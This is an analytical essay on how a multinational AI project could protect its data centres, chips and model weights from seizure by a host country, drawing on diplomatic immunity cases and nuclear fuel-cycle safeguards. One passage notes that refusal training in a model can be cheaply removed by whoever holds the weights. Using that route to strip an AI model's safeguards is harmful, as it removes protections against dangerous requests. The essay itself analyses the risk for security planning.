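CERN's agreements date from before the internet, but some newer ones deal specifically with data centres. A data embassy is a data centre in one country that a treaty or statute places under the legal protection of another state or an organisation. Estonia and Luxembourg signed the first data embassy agreement in June 2017. Estonia had suffered large cyberattacks ten years earlier and wanted copies of its essential records somewhere safe. It keeps its land, population and business registers and its official gazette at a data centre in Betzdorf, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* (2026). Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021.

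The ICRC signed its own agreement with Luxembourg in 2022, which took effect in September 2023. Raab-Gray and Marelli explain that, under the agreement, the ICRC's archives include all the data it owns, uses or holds, as well as the servers and software. Luxembourg may not interfere with any of this by "cyber means" or intercept the ICRC's communications, including data in transit. No Luxembourg official may enter the ICRC's part of a data centre without permission, even if the ICRC only rents the space.

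In a fire or other emergency that needs immediate action and could endanger safety, officials may assume that the ICRC consents to their entry. This exception is sensible for a building full of electrical equipment, particularly since ICRC staff may not be there. But an AI project shouldn't copy the wording unchanged, because a host could declare that the model itself was the emergency. The project could limit the exception to fire, flooding and injury, and allow firefighters into the building without giving them access to its computer systems.

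It also matters whether an organisation shares its servers with others. Raab-Gray and Marelli think that a separate set of rented servers could count as part of its premises, although no state has explicitly accepted this. If its data sits on a cloud company's shared machines, the building doesn't become its premises, but the data would still be inviolable as long as the organisation keeps some control over it. Raab-Gray and Marelli cite a test under which the organisation must be able to open, change and delete the data, or transfer it to someone else. A project might fail that test if it let a contractor store the weights where its own staff couldn't reach them.

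| Arrangement | Whom it protects | Main protection | Would it cover AI training and weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia–Luxembourg, 2017 | Estonia | Inviolable data and servers | The wording probably would, but its purpose is to back up state records |
| ICRC–Luxembourg, 2022 | The ICRC | The same, plus bans on hacking and interception | The wording probably would, but only for the ICRC's humanitarian work |
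| Bahrain's cloud law, 2018 | Foreign users of approved cloud services | Foreign law applies to their data | Possibly, but Bahrain can change the law |
| Saudi Arabia's draft AI hub law, 2025 | Foreign states and customers of data centres | Foreign law applies in designated data centres | It is meant for AI, but was still a draft in May 2026 |

Weights are data on a server, so they fall within the ICRC agreement's definitions of both archives and assets. The protected equipment includes computers, racks, network switches, cabling and power distribution units, which make up most of a training cluster. Still, lawyers interpret a treaty in light of its purpose. Luxembourg agreed to protect confidential humanitarian work, so it could fairly object if the ICRC began training a frontier model there. An AI project could borrow these definitions, but its agreement should explicitly name training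 runs, finished weights and partly trained copies.

The offers governments and companies made in 2026 are aimed more directly at AI. Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026) reported that in January the Abu Dhabi company G42 was trying to persuade foreign governments to keep data in its data centres under those governments' own laws. Saudi Arabia's draft law has three kinds of hub. In the strictest, only the guest country's law would apply. In the loosest, a private company would run foreign customers' work under the legal authority of a foreign state designated for each customer. In some hybrid versions, Saudi courts could help the foreign courts.

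In May, the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Bain published a framework for such deals. They recommend, for example, that the host and guest record every request for access and let an independent body review it, and that the guest have a tested plan for moving out. They also recommend time limits on any priority the host gets when its own demand for computing rises, so that the host doesn't crowd out the guest. These limits would matter if a host wanted a joint project's chips. The framework has no legal force, so countries would have to write its terms into a treaty or statute to make them binding.

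A treaty gives better protection than a statute, because the host's parliament can repeal a statute on its own. A data embassy usually has a single guest state, which can decide for itself how to respond to a breach. The members of a joint project would have to decide together, and the host would be one of them.

### What the host would still control

Even a perfectly drafted immunity would keep officials out of the data centre only for as long as they respected it, and it wouldn't secure the electricity supply. CERN's Swiss agreement has no guarantee of electricity. American authorities agreed in 1947 to use their powers to see that the UN's New York headquarters had electricity, water and other services on fair terms, and to treat its needs in a shortage like those of essential government agencies. An AI project should ask for the same promise, but a host would find it much harder to keep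 for a large AI data centre than for an office building.

Chips usually come from abroad. A treaty can exempt them from taxes and customs duties without obliging the country that makes them to grant an export licence. The host may control exports too, and could refuse to let the project move its own chips to another site. A treaty can deal with visas more easily, as CERN's Swiss agreement shows, but the host's officers still control entry at the airport. If officials break into the building, the agreement gives the project a legal claim against them but no way to physically stop them.

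Companies that work for the project may not share its immunity. CERN's own foreign staff are exempt from Swiss immigration restrictions, but its contractors' employees have to follow ordinary rules. The 1965 convention between France and Switzerland, as amended, places employees of firms that work on both sides of the border under the labour rules of the country where most of the work takes place. They need work permits if that country requires them. Disputes between CERN and its contractors go to independent arbitrators instead of national courts, but this protects only CERN from the courts, not the contractors.

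This would be a large gap in MacAskill's plan, where private companies would do the development. A property clause like CERN's would help because it covers property "whoever is holding it". The host would break the treaty if it took the project's weights from a contractor's server. But the clause wouldn't cover the contractor's own software, and the host could still order the company's engineers to explain how they had trained the model. The project could narrow the gap by keeping the weights on its own servers and directly employing everyone who can unlock them.

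## How well have these protections held?

Most hosts keep their promises. CERN has worked under its Swiss agreement since 1955, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has been based in Vienna since 1957. No host has seized anything from either organization.

CERN and the IAEA have operated for a combined 140 years or so without a seizure, but that record alone does not rule out a substantial risk. If the true risk were 2% a year, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing no seizure in that time, and a project facing that risk would have an 18% chance of losing its site within a decade. Many other international organisations have also kept their offices, which suggests that the usual risk is much lower than 2% a year.

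However, those hosts had little to gain. CERN publishes its results. The IAEA holds confidential information about other countries' nuclear programmes, but Austria has no nuclear weapons programme, and it benefits from the jobs and prestige the agency brings. In the formula for when a host keeps its word, G is close to zero and s is positive, so Austria would probably leave the IAEA alone even without a treaty. Its good behaviour is therefore weak evidence about how a host would treat a frontier AI model.

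The record also leaves out anything a host took in secret. In 2013, the German magazine Der Spiegel reported, based on documents Edward Snowden had leaked, that the US National Security Agency had broken the encryption on the UN's internal video conferences in New York. The United States, the UN's host, had promised to respect its inviolability. The agency didn't need to enter the building to get the information, and a host might not need to enter a project's building to copy an AI model.

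### The US embassy in Tehran, 1979–81

Embassies, like international organisations, have inviolable premises. The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations establishes this for embassies and requires the host state to protect them from intruders. On 4 November 1979, militant students overran the US embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage.

The International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning United States Diplomatic and Consular Staff in Tehran* (1980) explains when the 1979 occupation of the US embassy became an act of the Iranian state. The Court didn't have enough evidence that the students were acting for the state on the first day, but Iran had still broken its obligations because its authorities knew about the attack, could have stopped it and did nothing. The students became agents of the state once Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed the occupation and used the hostages to put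 pressure on the United States. By the same reasoning, a host that let protesters occupy an AI data centre would be responsible, though it could deny involvement while lawyers argued about the facts.

The United States went to the Court on 29 November. Sixteen days later, the judges unanimously ordered Iran to give back the embassy and free the hostages, and Iran publicly rejected the order. In the final judgment, on 24 May 1980, all fifteen judges again voted that Iran must release the hostages and hand over the premises, property and archives to a third country acting for the United States, but Iran did neither.

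Iran's foreign minister wrote to the Court that the United States had committed crimes in Iran. The judges held that this would be no defence even if true, because a host can expel diplomats or break off relations. An AI project's host could likewise act on a grievance lawfully, by giving notice and ending the headquarters agreement.

According to E-International Relations, the Algiers Accords of 19 January 1981 ended the crisis, and the hostages went free the next day. The United States had frozen about $12 billion of Iranian assets ten days after the attack. It released roughly $8 billion at first, but Iran immediately received less than $3 billion because most of the money went to repay American bank loans or cover claims against Iran. The United States also dropped its claim for reparations at the Court.

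Iran never gave the embassy back, and part of it is now a museum. The students pieced together documents that embassy staff had shredded and published them in dozens of volumes. Returning the originals wouldn't have made their contents secret again, and returning seized model weights wouldn't make those secret again either.

### UN offices in Yemen since 2024

The Houthis, an armed movement, control Yemen's capital, Sanaa, while most countries recognise a rival government based in Aden. Yemen is a party to the 1946 Convention on the UN's privileges and immunities, but the recognised government can't enforce it in Sanaa. An AI project could face the same problem if a civil war or coup left its host government without control of the area around a data centre.

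In June 2024, the Houthis detained 13 UN staff in a series of raids. That August, they entered the UN human rights office in Sanaa and took documents, furniture and vehicles. In October 2025, they raided a UN compound, questioned the people inside and confiscated phones, computers and servers. In January 2026, they removed communications equipment and vehicles from unoccupied UN offices.

The number of detainees has grown as well. By June 2026, the Houthis were holding 73 UN staff, according to Khabar Agency's *UN Reports 73 Staff Detained by Houthis, Demands Immediate Release* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Houthis Prosecute UN, Civil Society Staff in Yemen* (2026) reports that on 23 August they sent at least six detainees to a special criminal prosecutor, including a UN employee and a UN consultant. In late October, they released the body of Mohammad el Shami, whom they had reportedly detained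 in the 2024 raids. He was the second UN employee to die in their custody. Xinhua's *UN calls for release of staffers detained by Houthis* (2026) reports that his family learned of his death about a month after it happened. The UN has demanded an independent investigation and the release of all its staff.

The Houthis soon released the foreign staff they detained in the October 2025 raid, but they have held Yemeni employees for months or years. An AI project should expect a host to treat local staff more harshly too, since foreign governments press harder for the release of their own citizens.

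The UN can't take the Houthis to the International Court of Justice. It has moved its most senior official in Yemen to Aden and cut back its work in the north, but these steps hurt Yemenis who need aid more than they hurt the Houthi leadership. An AI project's threat to leave would be more persuasive if the host government itself relied on the project.

### UNRWA in East Jerusalem

UNRWA is the UN agency that runs schools, clinics and aid programmes for Palestinian refugees. Its headquarters compound was in East Jerusalem, which Israel regards as its own territory and the International Court of Justice regards as occupied. Israel accused UNRWA employees of taking part in Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, and the UN dismissed nine who might have been involved. In October 2024, Israel's parliament passed laws that banned UNRWA from operating on Israeli territory and barred Israeli officials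 from dealing with it. UNRWA's staff left the compound in January 2025, when the laws took effect.

The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice in December 2024 for an advisory opinion on Israel's duties towards the UN. On 22 October 2025, the Court advised that Israel must respect the inviolability of UN premises, including UNRWA's, and not interfere with UN property. It also found that Israel had not substantiated its claim that a significant part of UNRWA's workforce belonged to Hamas. Israel rejected the opinion.

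Less than seven weeks later, on 8 December, Israeli police and city officials entered the empty compound, took furniture and computer equipment, and replaced the UN flag with an Israeli one. They said UNRWA owed property tax, although the 1946 Convention exempts the UN from direct taxes. On 20 January 2026, Israeli bulldozers began demolishing buildings there.

At the end of December 2025, the Israeli parliament also passed a law to cut off water, electricity and communications to UNRWA sites and to allow the state to take over the agency's headquarters compound and main training centre in the city. A law like this would harm an AI project far more, because a data centre stops working as soon as its power fails, while a school can stay open for a while with a generator and a water tank.

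In late August 2026, Israeli forces entered and stayed in the Kalandia Training Centre in East Jerusalem, one of the UN's oldest vocational schools for Palestinian refugees. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called the entry unlawful and demanded the site back (Arab News, *UN chief blasts ‘unlawful’ Israeli entry into UNRWA’s Kalandia center*, 2026). Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu again cited the involvement of UNRWA employees in terrorism (i24NEWS, *UN condemns 'unlawful seizure' of UNRWA facility in East Jerusalem*, 2026). Israeli officials also argued that the Jewish National Fund had owned the land since 1937. The city planned to put a school, a mosque and sports facilities there (Wiredesk, *Israeli forces seize UNRWA training centre in occupied East Jerusalem*, 2026).

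Middle East Monitor's *Israel seized refugee agency’s last major facility in Jerusalem* (2026) reports the seizure of Kalandia, which a senior UNRWA official described as the agency's last major facility in the city. UNRWA has also accused the city of seizing its facilities in Shuafat, but the city disputes the accusation, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UNRWA accuses Jerusalem of seizing Shuafat facilities amid property dispute*.

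Israel has an independent judiciary, but parliament had passed the laws, and the Supreme Court refused to suspend them in January 2025. Judges give an organisation the least help when the legislature itself has acted against it.

### NATO's departure from France, 1966–67

France showed how a host can remove an international organisation without seizing anything. NATO's military headquarters, SHAPE, was then at Rocquencourt, near Paris, and the United States had bases across the country. On 7 March 1966, President Charles de Gaulle told President Lyndon Johnson that France would leave NATO's integrated military command but stay in the alliance. At the end of the month, his government gave allied headquarters and troops until 1 April 1967 to leave.

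France's deadline gave NATO about a year to leave, which matched the notice period in the 1952 protocol on its military headquarters. The United States complained that most of its own base agreements with France were meant to last as long as the North Atlantic Treaty, but it left anyway. SHAPE, NATO's military headquarters in Europe, closed its French site on 30 March 1967 and opened the next day at Casteau in Belgium, in buildings that Belgium had put up within months on an army camp. NATO's political headquarters moved from Paris to Brussels that October.

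The move was expensive because the Americans had to leave behind buildings and other installations they had paid for. In December 1974, President Gerald Ford accepted $100 million from France as full settlement for the relocation of American forces. The allies had paid most of the moving costs at the time and waited more than seven years for this contribution. France lost its influence over the integrated command, which it rejoined only in 2009.

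Unlike the victim of a seizure, NATO kept everything it could move. It took its files, equipment and staff to Belgium, and it could keep its old headquarters running until the new one was ready. An AI project treated the same way by its host would keep its weights and researchers, and could take its chips as well. The host would get only an empty building and a power connection, which would give it little reason to end a profitable partnership.

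A year would still be a short time to move a large AI project. A military headquarters can work from hastily built offices, but a training site needs hundreds of megawatts of power. NATO had a willing second host, and an AI project would be safer if it had arranged one in advance.

### US sanctions on the International Criminal Court

A friendly host can't always protect an organisation from other countries. The International Criminal Court, based in The Hague, has an agreement with the Netherlands that binds the Dutch government but not the United States, which isn't a member of the court.

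In February 2025, the United States imposed sanctions on the ICC's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court issued arrest warrants for Netanyahu and his former defence minister. Court staff interviewed for *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025) said that Microsoft then cancelled Khan's email address and that his British bank accounts were blocked. Microsoft has denied ever suspending services to the court as a whole.

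European companies often went further than the sanctions required. A Dutch bank cancelled the credit card of an ICC judge, Luz Ibáñez Carranza, who said some banks were "terrified" about their relations with American ones (*Credit cards cancelled, Google accounts closed*). Another judge, Nicolas Guillou, booked a hotel in his native France through the American company Expedia, and the booking disappeared hours later (Euronews, 2026). By October 2026, the United States had sanctioned 13 of the court's judges and officials.

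The ICC tried to depend less on American companies. At the start of 2025, more than 90% of the court's work relied on them directly or indirectly, an ICC official said, according to the Asser Institute's *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026). By September 2026, the court had stopped using Microsoft's software, according to ANP's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026). But choosing a local supplier didn't always help. CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026) reported that ProcoliX, a Dutch company that provided cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the court.

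On 9 October 2026, the United States sanctioned the court itself. According to *'Piece by piece'* (Quell, 2026), the measures cut it off from American financial services, technology companies and the use of dollars, and give American companies six months to end their dealings with it. The Netherlands and seven other US allies, including Britain, Japan and Canada, objected in a joint statement.

The host state's support may give the International Criminal Court little protection, as the position of its bank, ABN Amro, shows. The Dutch state is the bank's largest shareholder, but the bank's clearing division, which made a net profit of €298 million in 2025, has a large American business. *ABN Amro caught in crossfire amid ICC sanctions* (Gore-Langton, 2026) explains that the United States could fine, prosecute or sanction the bank if it keeps serving the court after the sanctions take full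 effect on 7 April 2027. The law is vague enough that other companies can't tell whether they are at risk.

The EU could activate its blocking statute, a law that forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions. In *The Clock Is Ticking*, Reboul (2026) urges the European Commission to do this before the temporary American exemptions expire. James Patrick Sexton, a sanctions researcher at the Asser Institute, doubts it would work, because most companies would rather pay an EU fine than lose access to the American financial system. Sexton suggests that the Netherlands offer guarantees to companies that keep working for the court.

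US pressure may already be affecting the ICC's rules. Before the court's 125 member states met at the end of November, diplomats thought an agreement on reforms was unlikely. But several said privately that members could clarify the court's power to prosecute sitting leaders of non-member countries, which is one of the main American complaints (van den Berg (2026), in *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*). If they did, the United States would have gained something from an international organisation without entering its premises.

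An AI project in Europe would be at least as exposed as the ICC, because American-designed chips would be harder to replace than the court's word processors. Sanctions wouldn't stop chips that were already running, but they could cut off repairs, software updates and the next generation of hardware. The partnership of bridge powers that Abecassis and colleagues propose would be most at risk, because it is meant to work without the United States. Bringing the United States in would make sanctions much less likely, but it might also put half of the chips on American soil, as in MacAskill's plan.

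### What a breach costs the host

The consequences of breaking the rules depended much more on whether other countries had leverage over the violator, and were willing to use it, than on how clearly the treaty forbade the breach. Of the governments and movements that broke the rules, Iran suffered the most, mainly because the United States was holding billions of dollars of its money. The Houthis were already under heavy sanctions, so further penalties had little effect on them. Israel faced widespread condemnation but no UN sanctions, and its most important ally, the United States, also opposed UNRWA.

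No international ruling got any of these premises back. A country that wins a case at the International Court of Justice can ask the UN Security Council to enforce the judgment, but each of the five permanent members can veto the request. In January 1980, the Soviet Union vetoed sanctions against Iran while Iran was ignoring the Court's first order. In 1986, the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply with a judgment that Nicaragua had won against it. If the United States, Britain or France hosted an AI project, it could also veto enforcement against itself.

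Iran, the Houthis and Israel all acted during a revolution, a war or a bitter political conflict. None of them broke the rules because an office was valuable. This is somewhat reassuring if the host is stable and gets on well with its partners, but it also means that these cases can't show how well immunities work when the host has a lot to gain from violating them.

The earlier formula gives a rough idea of the difference. In the first example, the patient host leaves the project alone as long as the assets it could seize are worth no more than 90. If breaking a headquarters agreement added 5 to the host's expected punishment of 40, that limit would rise to 95. This could protect a project whose assets were worth 92, but not one with a decisive model worth 150.

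A headquarters agreement can still make the other penalties for a seizure easier to impose. If a host breaks a treaty, international law lets the injured states respond with proportionate measures that would otherwise be illegal, such as withholding payments they owe it. If the agreement clearly banned the host from entering the data centre, the other members would also have less to argue about before they acted.

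## How did planners of shared nuclear plants guard against seizure?

Planners of shared nuclear plants have worried since 1946 that a host country could seize a plant and use it to make bombs. They have expected little from legal promises. Most of their proposals try to make a seizure slow, obvious or useless, so that other countries have time to respond.

### What a host could do with an enrichment plant

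Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations need 3 to 5%, and bombs usually need about 90%. Enrichment plants raise this share. Modern ones use centrifuges, cylinders that spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules collect near the wall. A host that wanted bombs could make the material for them with the same centrifuges that had been making reactor fuel.

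The host would also start with most of the enrichment done, because going from natural uranium to 4% takes about three-quarters of the separation work needed to reach 90%. A large power reactor uses roughly 20 tonnes of 4% fuel a year. A plant just big enough to supply it could instead make weapons-grade uranium for about 20 bombs a year, at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 each. With a stock of 4% fuel, the plant could in theory produce enough for the first bomb in about five days. Adapting the plant would take extra time, and the host would still have to build the bomb.

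### A balance of plants

Seven months after Hiroshima, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making material for bombs. Five consultants wrote the report for the US State Department, including Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory. It is better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Dean Acheson, the official who oversaw the work, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants.

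*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that an international Authority run the dangerous plants, while countries could still run research reactors and, later, some power stations under licence. It rejected leaving the dangerous plants in national hands and relying on inspectors, who would have to work out what a lawful plant was really for. If only the Authority could mine uranium, a national mine would be illegal in itself and an "unambiguous danger signal", so nobody would need to judge the country's motives.

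The Authority's plants would still have to be in some country. The consultants didn't think it could defend them against the host's army, and they expected a UN guard to be "little more than a token". So they wanted the Authority's charter to spread plants and stockpiles across countries in a "strategic balance". If one country seized the plants on its territory, others would have similar plants on theirs. Countries might bid against each other for the safer power stations, but the dangerous plants would go where security required. A country chosen to host one could pick the site within its borders and use the electricity.

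Other precautions would slow a host's bomb-making after a seizure. The Authority would keep its stocks of bomb material as small as it sensibly could, and would dilute or "denature" them where possible to make them hard to use in weapons. The consultants estimated that a country would need "a year or more" after a seizure to make enough bombs to influence a war. Other countries would treat the seizure as a warning and use that time to prepare.

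This would have protected large countries better than small ones. A member with no plant of its own would have had to hope that a stronger country responded. The response might also have ended the project, because the consultants expected the United States to take over the plants on its soil and prepare for atomic war. Every other host would have had the same reason to take over its plants, so one seizure could quickly have led to several.

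Denaturing plutonium, which meant changing its mix of isotopes to make it unsuitable for bombs, was a weaker safeguard than the consultants hoped. In 1962, the United States successfully tested a bomb made from reactor-grade plutonium, whose isotope mix is also unfavourable for bombs.

The balance would also have taken years to build, because the plants that had produced material for the first bombs, at Oak Ridge and Hanford, were both in the United States. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* admitted that other countries could find no security in this arrangement except by trusting America or starting secret programmes of their own. But it also reassured American readers that the plants would stay where they were throughout the transition, so that if the plan broke down, "we shall be in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". The report left the length of the transition to negotiators,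 and until it ended, the United States would have been the only host that could leave the plan and keep a working set of plants.

### The argument at the United Nations

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as his negotiator, presented a revised version of the plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission in June 1946. He added punishments for violators and barred permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing them. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying all existing ones within three months of the ban taking effect.

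The two sides never agreed on whether the ban or the controls should come first. Gromyko argued that the only purpose of controls was to enforce a ban, so it was pointless to set them up before the ban existed. The Americans refused to give up their bombs until a working system could stop others from making them. Gromyko also called the American plan "a sort of international trust" that American financial and industrial monopolies would command, according to the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948).

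Later that year, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Andrei Vyshinsky, told the General Assembly that an international owner could paralyse the development of many countries. He added that its inspectors would in effect give American commanders a map of military targets in the Soviet Union. India would not accept international ownership of uranium while oil stayed in private hands.

At the United Nations' *Hundred and Forty-Eighth Meeting* (1948), Dmitry Manuilsky, who represented Soviet Ukraine, asked "who would control that control agency?" He expected the United States to have most of the votes. A French delegate had suggested filling the agency with people of unquestionable integrity, but Manuilsky pointed out that the Security Council had spent two years looking for a governor for Trieste without finding one. At the same meeting, Sweden's delegate, who broadly supported the majority's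 plan, said nobody had yet worked out where to put the plants or how to set the quotas.

Vyshinsky proposed dividing raw materials and atomic fuel among countries by quota and letting them keep their own plants. The Western governments wanted the quotas to cover the plants, which the international agency would own. The General Assembly approved the Western plan in November 1948 by 40 votes to 6, but it couldn't make the Soviet Union take part.

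The commission's six permanent members tried again in August 1949. Britain circulated a list of principles, one of which was that a treaty should distribute dangerous plants by quota. Another would have denied host countries any ownership or say over the plants on their territory in matters affecting security. The list gave no figures and named no hosts.

The Soviet delegate, Yakov Malik, thought the timetable revealed the plan's real aim. He said that control would begin at once over raw materials everywhere, while American fuel plants would stay free of it indefinitely. Canada's representative had suggested producing only as much nuclear fuel as working plants needed. Malik replied that he knew of no such plants in Britain, Canada or France, so the United States would do all the producing. His American counterpart, John Hickerson, challenged him to find any passage in the approved plan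 that put raw materials first. Hickerson had also asked whether the Soviet Union would accept anything other than national ownership, and had not yet received an answer, according to the United Nations' *International Control of Atomic Energy* (1949).

Malik had found a real conflict between two of the safeguards proposed in 1946. Building few new plants would keep stocks small but leave the existing host with most of the capacity, while building plants in more countries to create a balance would produce more dangerous material. His suspicion about raw materials also had some basis, since the 1946 consultants had wanted to start with them. However, the Soviet Union was not a disinterested critic, as it was building a bomb throughout these talks and tested one on 29 August 1949.

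The General Assembly suspended the commission's work that November. MacAskill's plan for an AI project has both features that the Soviet delegates complained about, because it gives the United States half the compute and a majority of the votes.

### Breaking out with a multinational plant

Interest in shared plants revived after inspectors learned in 2002 and 2003 how far Iran's enrichment programme had advanced. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, asked an expert group to study the options. Bruno Pellaud, who had run the agency's inspections, chaired the group. The IAEA published its report, *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, in February 2005 as INFCIRC/640.

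The group considered what would happen if a host "broke out" with a multinational plant by expelling the foreign staff, leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and running the plant without international control. A state can legally leave the treaty with three months' notice, and leaving ends the inspections that the treaty requires.

Pellaud's group thought a mixed workforce would make a breakout harder, because colleagues from other countries would be watching. That should help against secret misuse, but less against a host that has decided to act openly, since expelling those colleagues is the first step. The expelled staff would at least know which machines were running and how much uranium was in the building when they left.

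Eurodif looked safe to the group because only France had the plant and the technology. France already had nuclear weapons, so it had little reason to break out of the arrangement to build them. But this did not guarantee that partners would receive their share of the fuel, as Iran's experience shows.

A warning is useful only if somebody acts on it. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the treaty the next month. It tested its first nuclear device almost four years later, in October 2006. Although North Korea owned its plants and may already have had some plutonium, other governments had far more time to act than the year that the 1946 consultants counted on. They negotiated and applied pressure, but none was willing to risk a war.

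### An enrichment plant on IAEA land

In 2006, Germany's foreign minister, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, suggested putting a new enrichment plant under the IAEA's authority. The host country would let the agency administer a piece of land and give it some sovereign rights there. A group of countries or companies would pay for the plant and hire a commercial operator. The IAEA would control access to the site and decide when fuel could leave, using criteria agreed in advance. Germany later called this the Multilateral Enrichment Sanctuary Project.

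The proposal deals well with a host that withholds fuel, because neither the host nor the companies that built the plant could turn a customer away over a political quarrel. A breakout is harder to prevent. The IAEA has inspectors and lawyers but no soldiers, and the host would still control the roads and power lines leading to the site. Special status for the land would make a takeover an obvious breach, much as inviolability does for CERN, and would give the host's officials fewer excuses to be inside.

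No host and group of investors ever came together to build the plant. Existing companies could enrich as much uranium as the world's reactors needed, so a new competitor would have struggled to pay for itself. Many developing countries also suspected that such schemes were meant to get them to give up enrichment.

In December 2010, the IAEA's board approved a cheaper option, a reserve of low-enriched uranium for countries whose normal supply failed. The reserve opened in Kazakhstan in 2019. Kazakhstan could seize the uranium, but it has no enrichment plant to turn it into bomb material, so it would gain only reactor fuel that it could buy on the open market. The reserve follows the 1946 advice to store material in a form of little use for weapons, and it does not need a balance of plants because it has no enrichment machines.

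### Machines the host can't copy or repair

A supplier can also hide how the centrifuges work. Under "black box" supply, the host receives finished centrifuges and runs the plant, but the supplier keeps the designs and manufacturing methods secret. Since 2011, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the main association of nuclear exporters, has called in its guidelines for members to export enrichment equipment only on terms that prevent the buyer from copying it. Even France accepted black-box centrifuges for the plant that replaced Eurodif's.

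The industry had learned this when A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, stole centrifuge designs in the 1970s. He worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, an enrichment company set up by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. He took the designs home to Pakistan, and his network later sold the technology to Iran.

Even if black boxes stop a host from building a second plant, the host can still misuse the first. Good centrifuges run for many years without repairs. In 2006, Geoffrey Forden, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and John Thomson, a former British diplomat, proposed that an international partnership including Iran enrich uranium there. It would use advanced centrifuges that would wreck themselves if anyone stopped them to modify the plant. Iran would find the machines hard to repair and couldn't make replacements.

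The engineering idea is plausible. As a long rotor slows down, it passes through speeds at which it vibrates violently, and without careful control it can break apart. A host that wanted to rearrange the pipes between its centrifuges for bomb production would first have to stop the centrifuges, which might destroy them.

Forden and Thomson's safeguard would make seizure less attractive, but it has at least three weaknesses. First, the host could leave the centrifuges spinning and feed the enriched uranium through them again, which is less efficient but needs much less rebuilding. Second, Iran might not have depended on foreign replacements for long, because by 2008 it was testing its own centrifuges with carbon-fibre rotors. Third, because the plant would destroy itself if it stopped, the host could threaten to ruin the partners' investment by cutting the power. Backup generators would reduce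 this threat but not remove it.

### Whose soil?

Talks between Iran and the United States in 2025 revived the idea of a shared plant for Iran. Iranian negotiators reportedly suggested a consortium in which neighbours such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates would help finance and oversee enrichment in Iran. According to press accounts, an American proposal at the end of May also included a regional consortium. It would have let Iran continue some low-level enrichment until the consortium's plant was ready, then required it to stop enriching on its own territory.

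Iran feared that the host of a plant abroad could cut off its supply, as France had done. The United States feared that Iran could expel its partners from a plant on Iranian soil and use it to make bombs. No choice of location could remove both fears. They might have been reduced by using machines whose workings were hidden from the host, employing foreign staff and keeping a stock of finished fuel in each country, but Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, rejected the American proposal on 4 June 2025. Israel attacked Iran nine days later, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June.

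By then, the safety margin had almost gone. The 2015 nuclear deal had aimed to keep Iran at least a year from having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. After the United States left the deal and Iran expanded its programme, Western estimates of that time fell to a week or two. The strikes heavily damaged the enrichment plants, but at the end of 2025 the IAEA still couldn't verify what had happened to Iran's highly enriched uranium, a stock of a few hundred kilograms that is much easier to move or hide than a hall of centrifuges.

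### What carries over to an AI project

Model weights are more like that stock than like the plant, and they are even easier to hide.

The delay before a host can use a seized nuclear plant makes a large difference in the earlier formula. If the impatient host has to wait a year to use seized assets worth 80, they are worth only 40 to it today. Retaliation cancels out that 40, so the host prefers the 10 it gets from cooperating.

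A patient host that could seize a decisive model worth 150 is harder to deter. A one-year wait would reduce its gain only from 110 to 95, still well above the 50 it gets from cooperating. But if the other members had an even chance of stopping the host during that year, its expected gain would fall to 27.5, and it would leave the project alone. For a model this valuable, nearly all the protection comes from what the other members do during the delay.

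A host with enough chips could run copied weights the same day. It would still need time, perhaps months, to turn the model into military or economic power, but the other members might not know it had copied the weights. The 1946 plan made seizure visible by banning countries from doing any of the dangerous nuclear work themselves. A ban on training rival frontier models could similarly expose a host that began a large training run of its own. Running a stolen model is harder to spot, because it uses the same kind of data centre as ordinary commercial AI. A host with few chips would have to seize the project's data centre too, which the others would notice.

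A partly trained model is roughly comparable to low-enriched uranium. Three-quarters of the way through a training run, most of the computing work needed to produce the final weights has been done, and a host with the saved weights and the training code could finish training on whatever chips it had. A project would therefore need to guard the weights saved during training as well as the finished model.

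Training AI models to refuse dangerous requests is a weaker counterpart to denaturing, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Researchers have repeatedly removed such safeguards from openly released models at little cost, and a host could do the same with a stolen model.

The balance that planners sought in 1946 by spreading nuclear plants among countries would be much cheaper to create with model weights. A second enrichment plant costs billions, but once the project has trained a model, it could give every member a copy for almost nothing. A host that seized the model would then gain no monopoly on it. But each extra copy would give thieves another target, and members with few chips would get much less use out of theirs.

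Forden and Thomson's self-destroying centrifuges resemble proposals for disabling AI chips remotely. But a working centrifuge can't be copied the way model weights can, so their safeguard only has to act when the host starts to tamper with the plant. A shut-off switch at a data centre has to act before anyone copies the weights to another site.

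## Would spreading data centres across countries prevent a takeover?

The planners of 1946 wanted a "strategic balance" of nuclear plants so that no country could seize them all. Two AI proposals apply a similar idea to data centres. The draft treaty in MacAskill's Forethought note would put half of the project's compute in the United States and half on the territory of other founding members. MacAskill gives the United States this large share because it would make the project more attractive to the country, and because electricity is generally cheaper there and easier to expand than in other likely founding countries.

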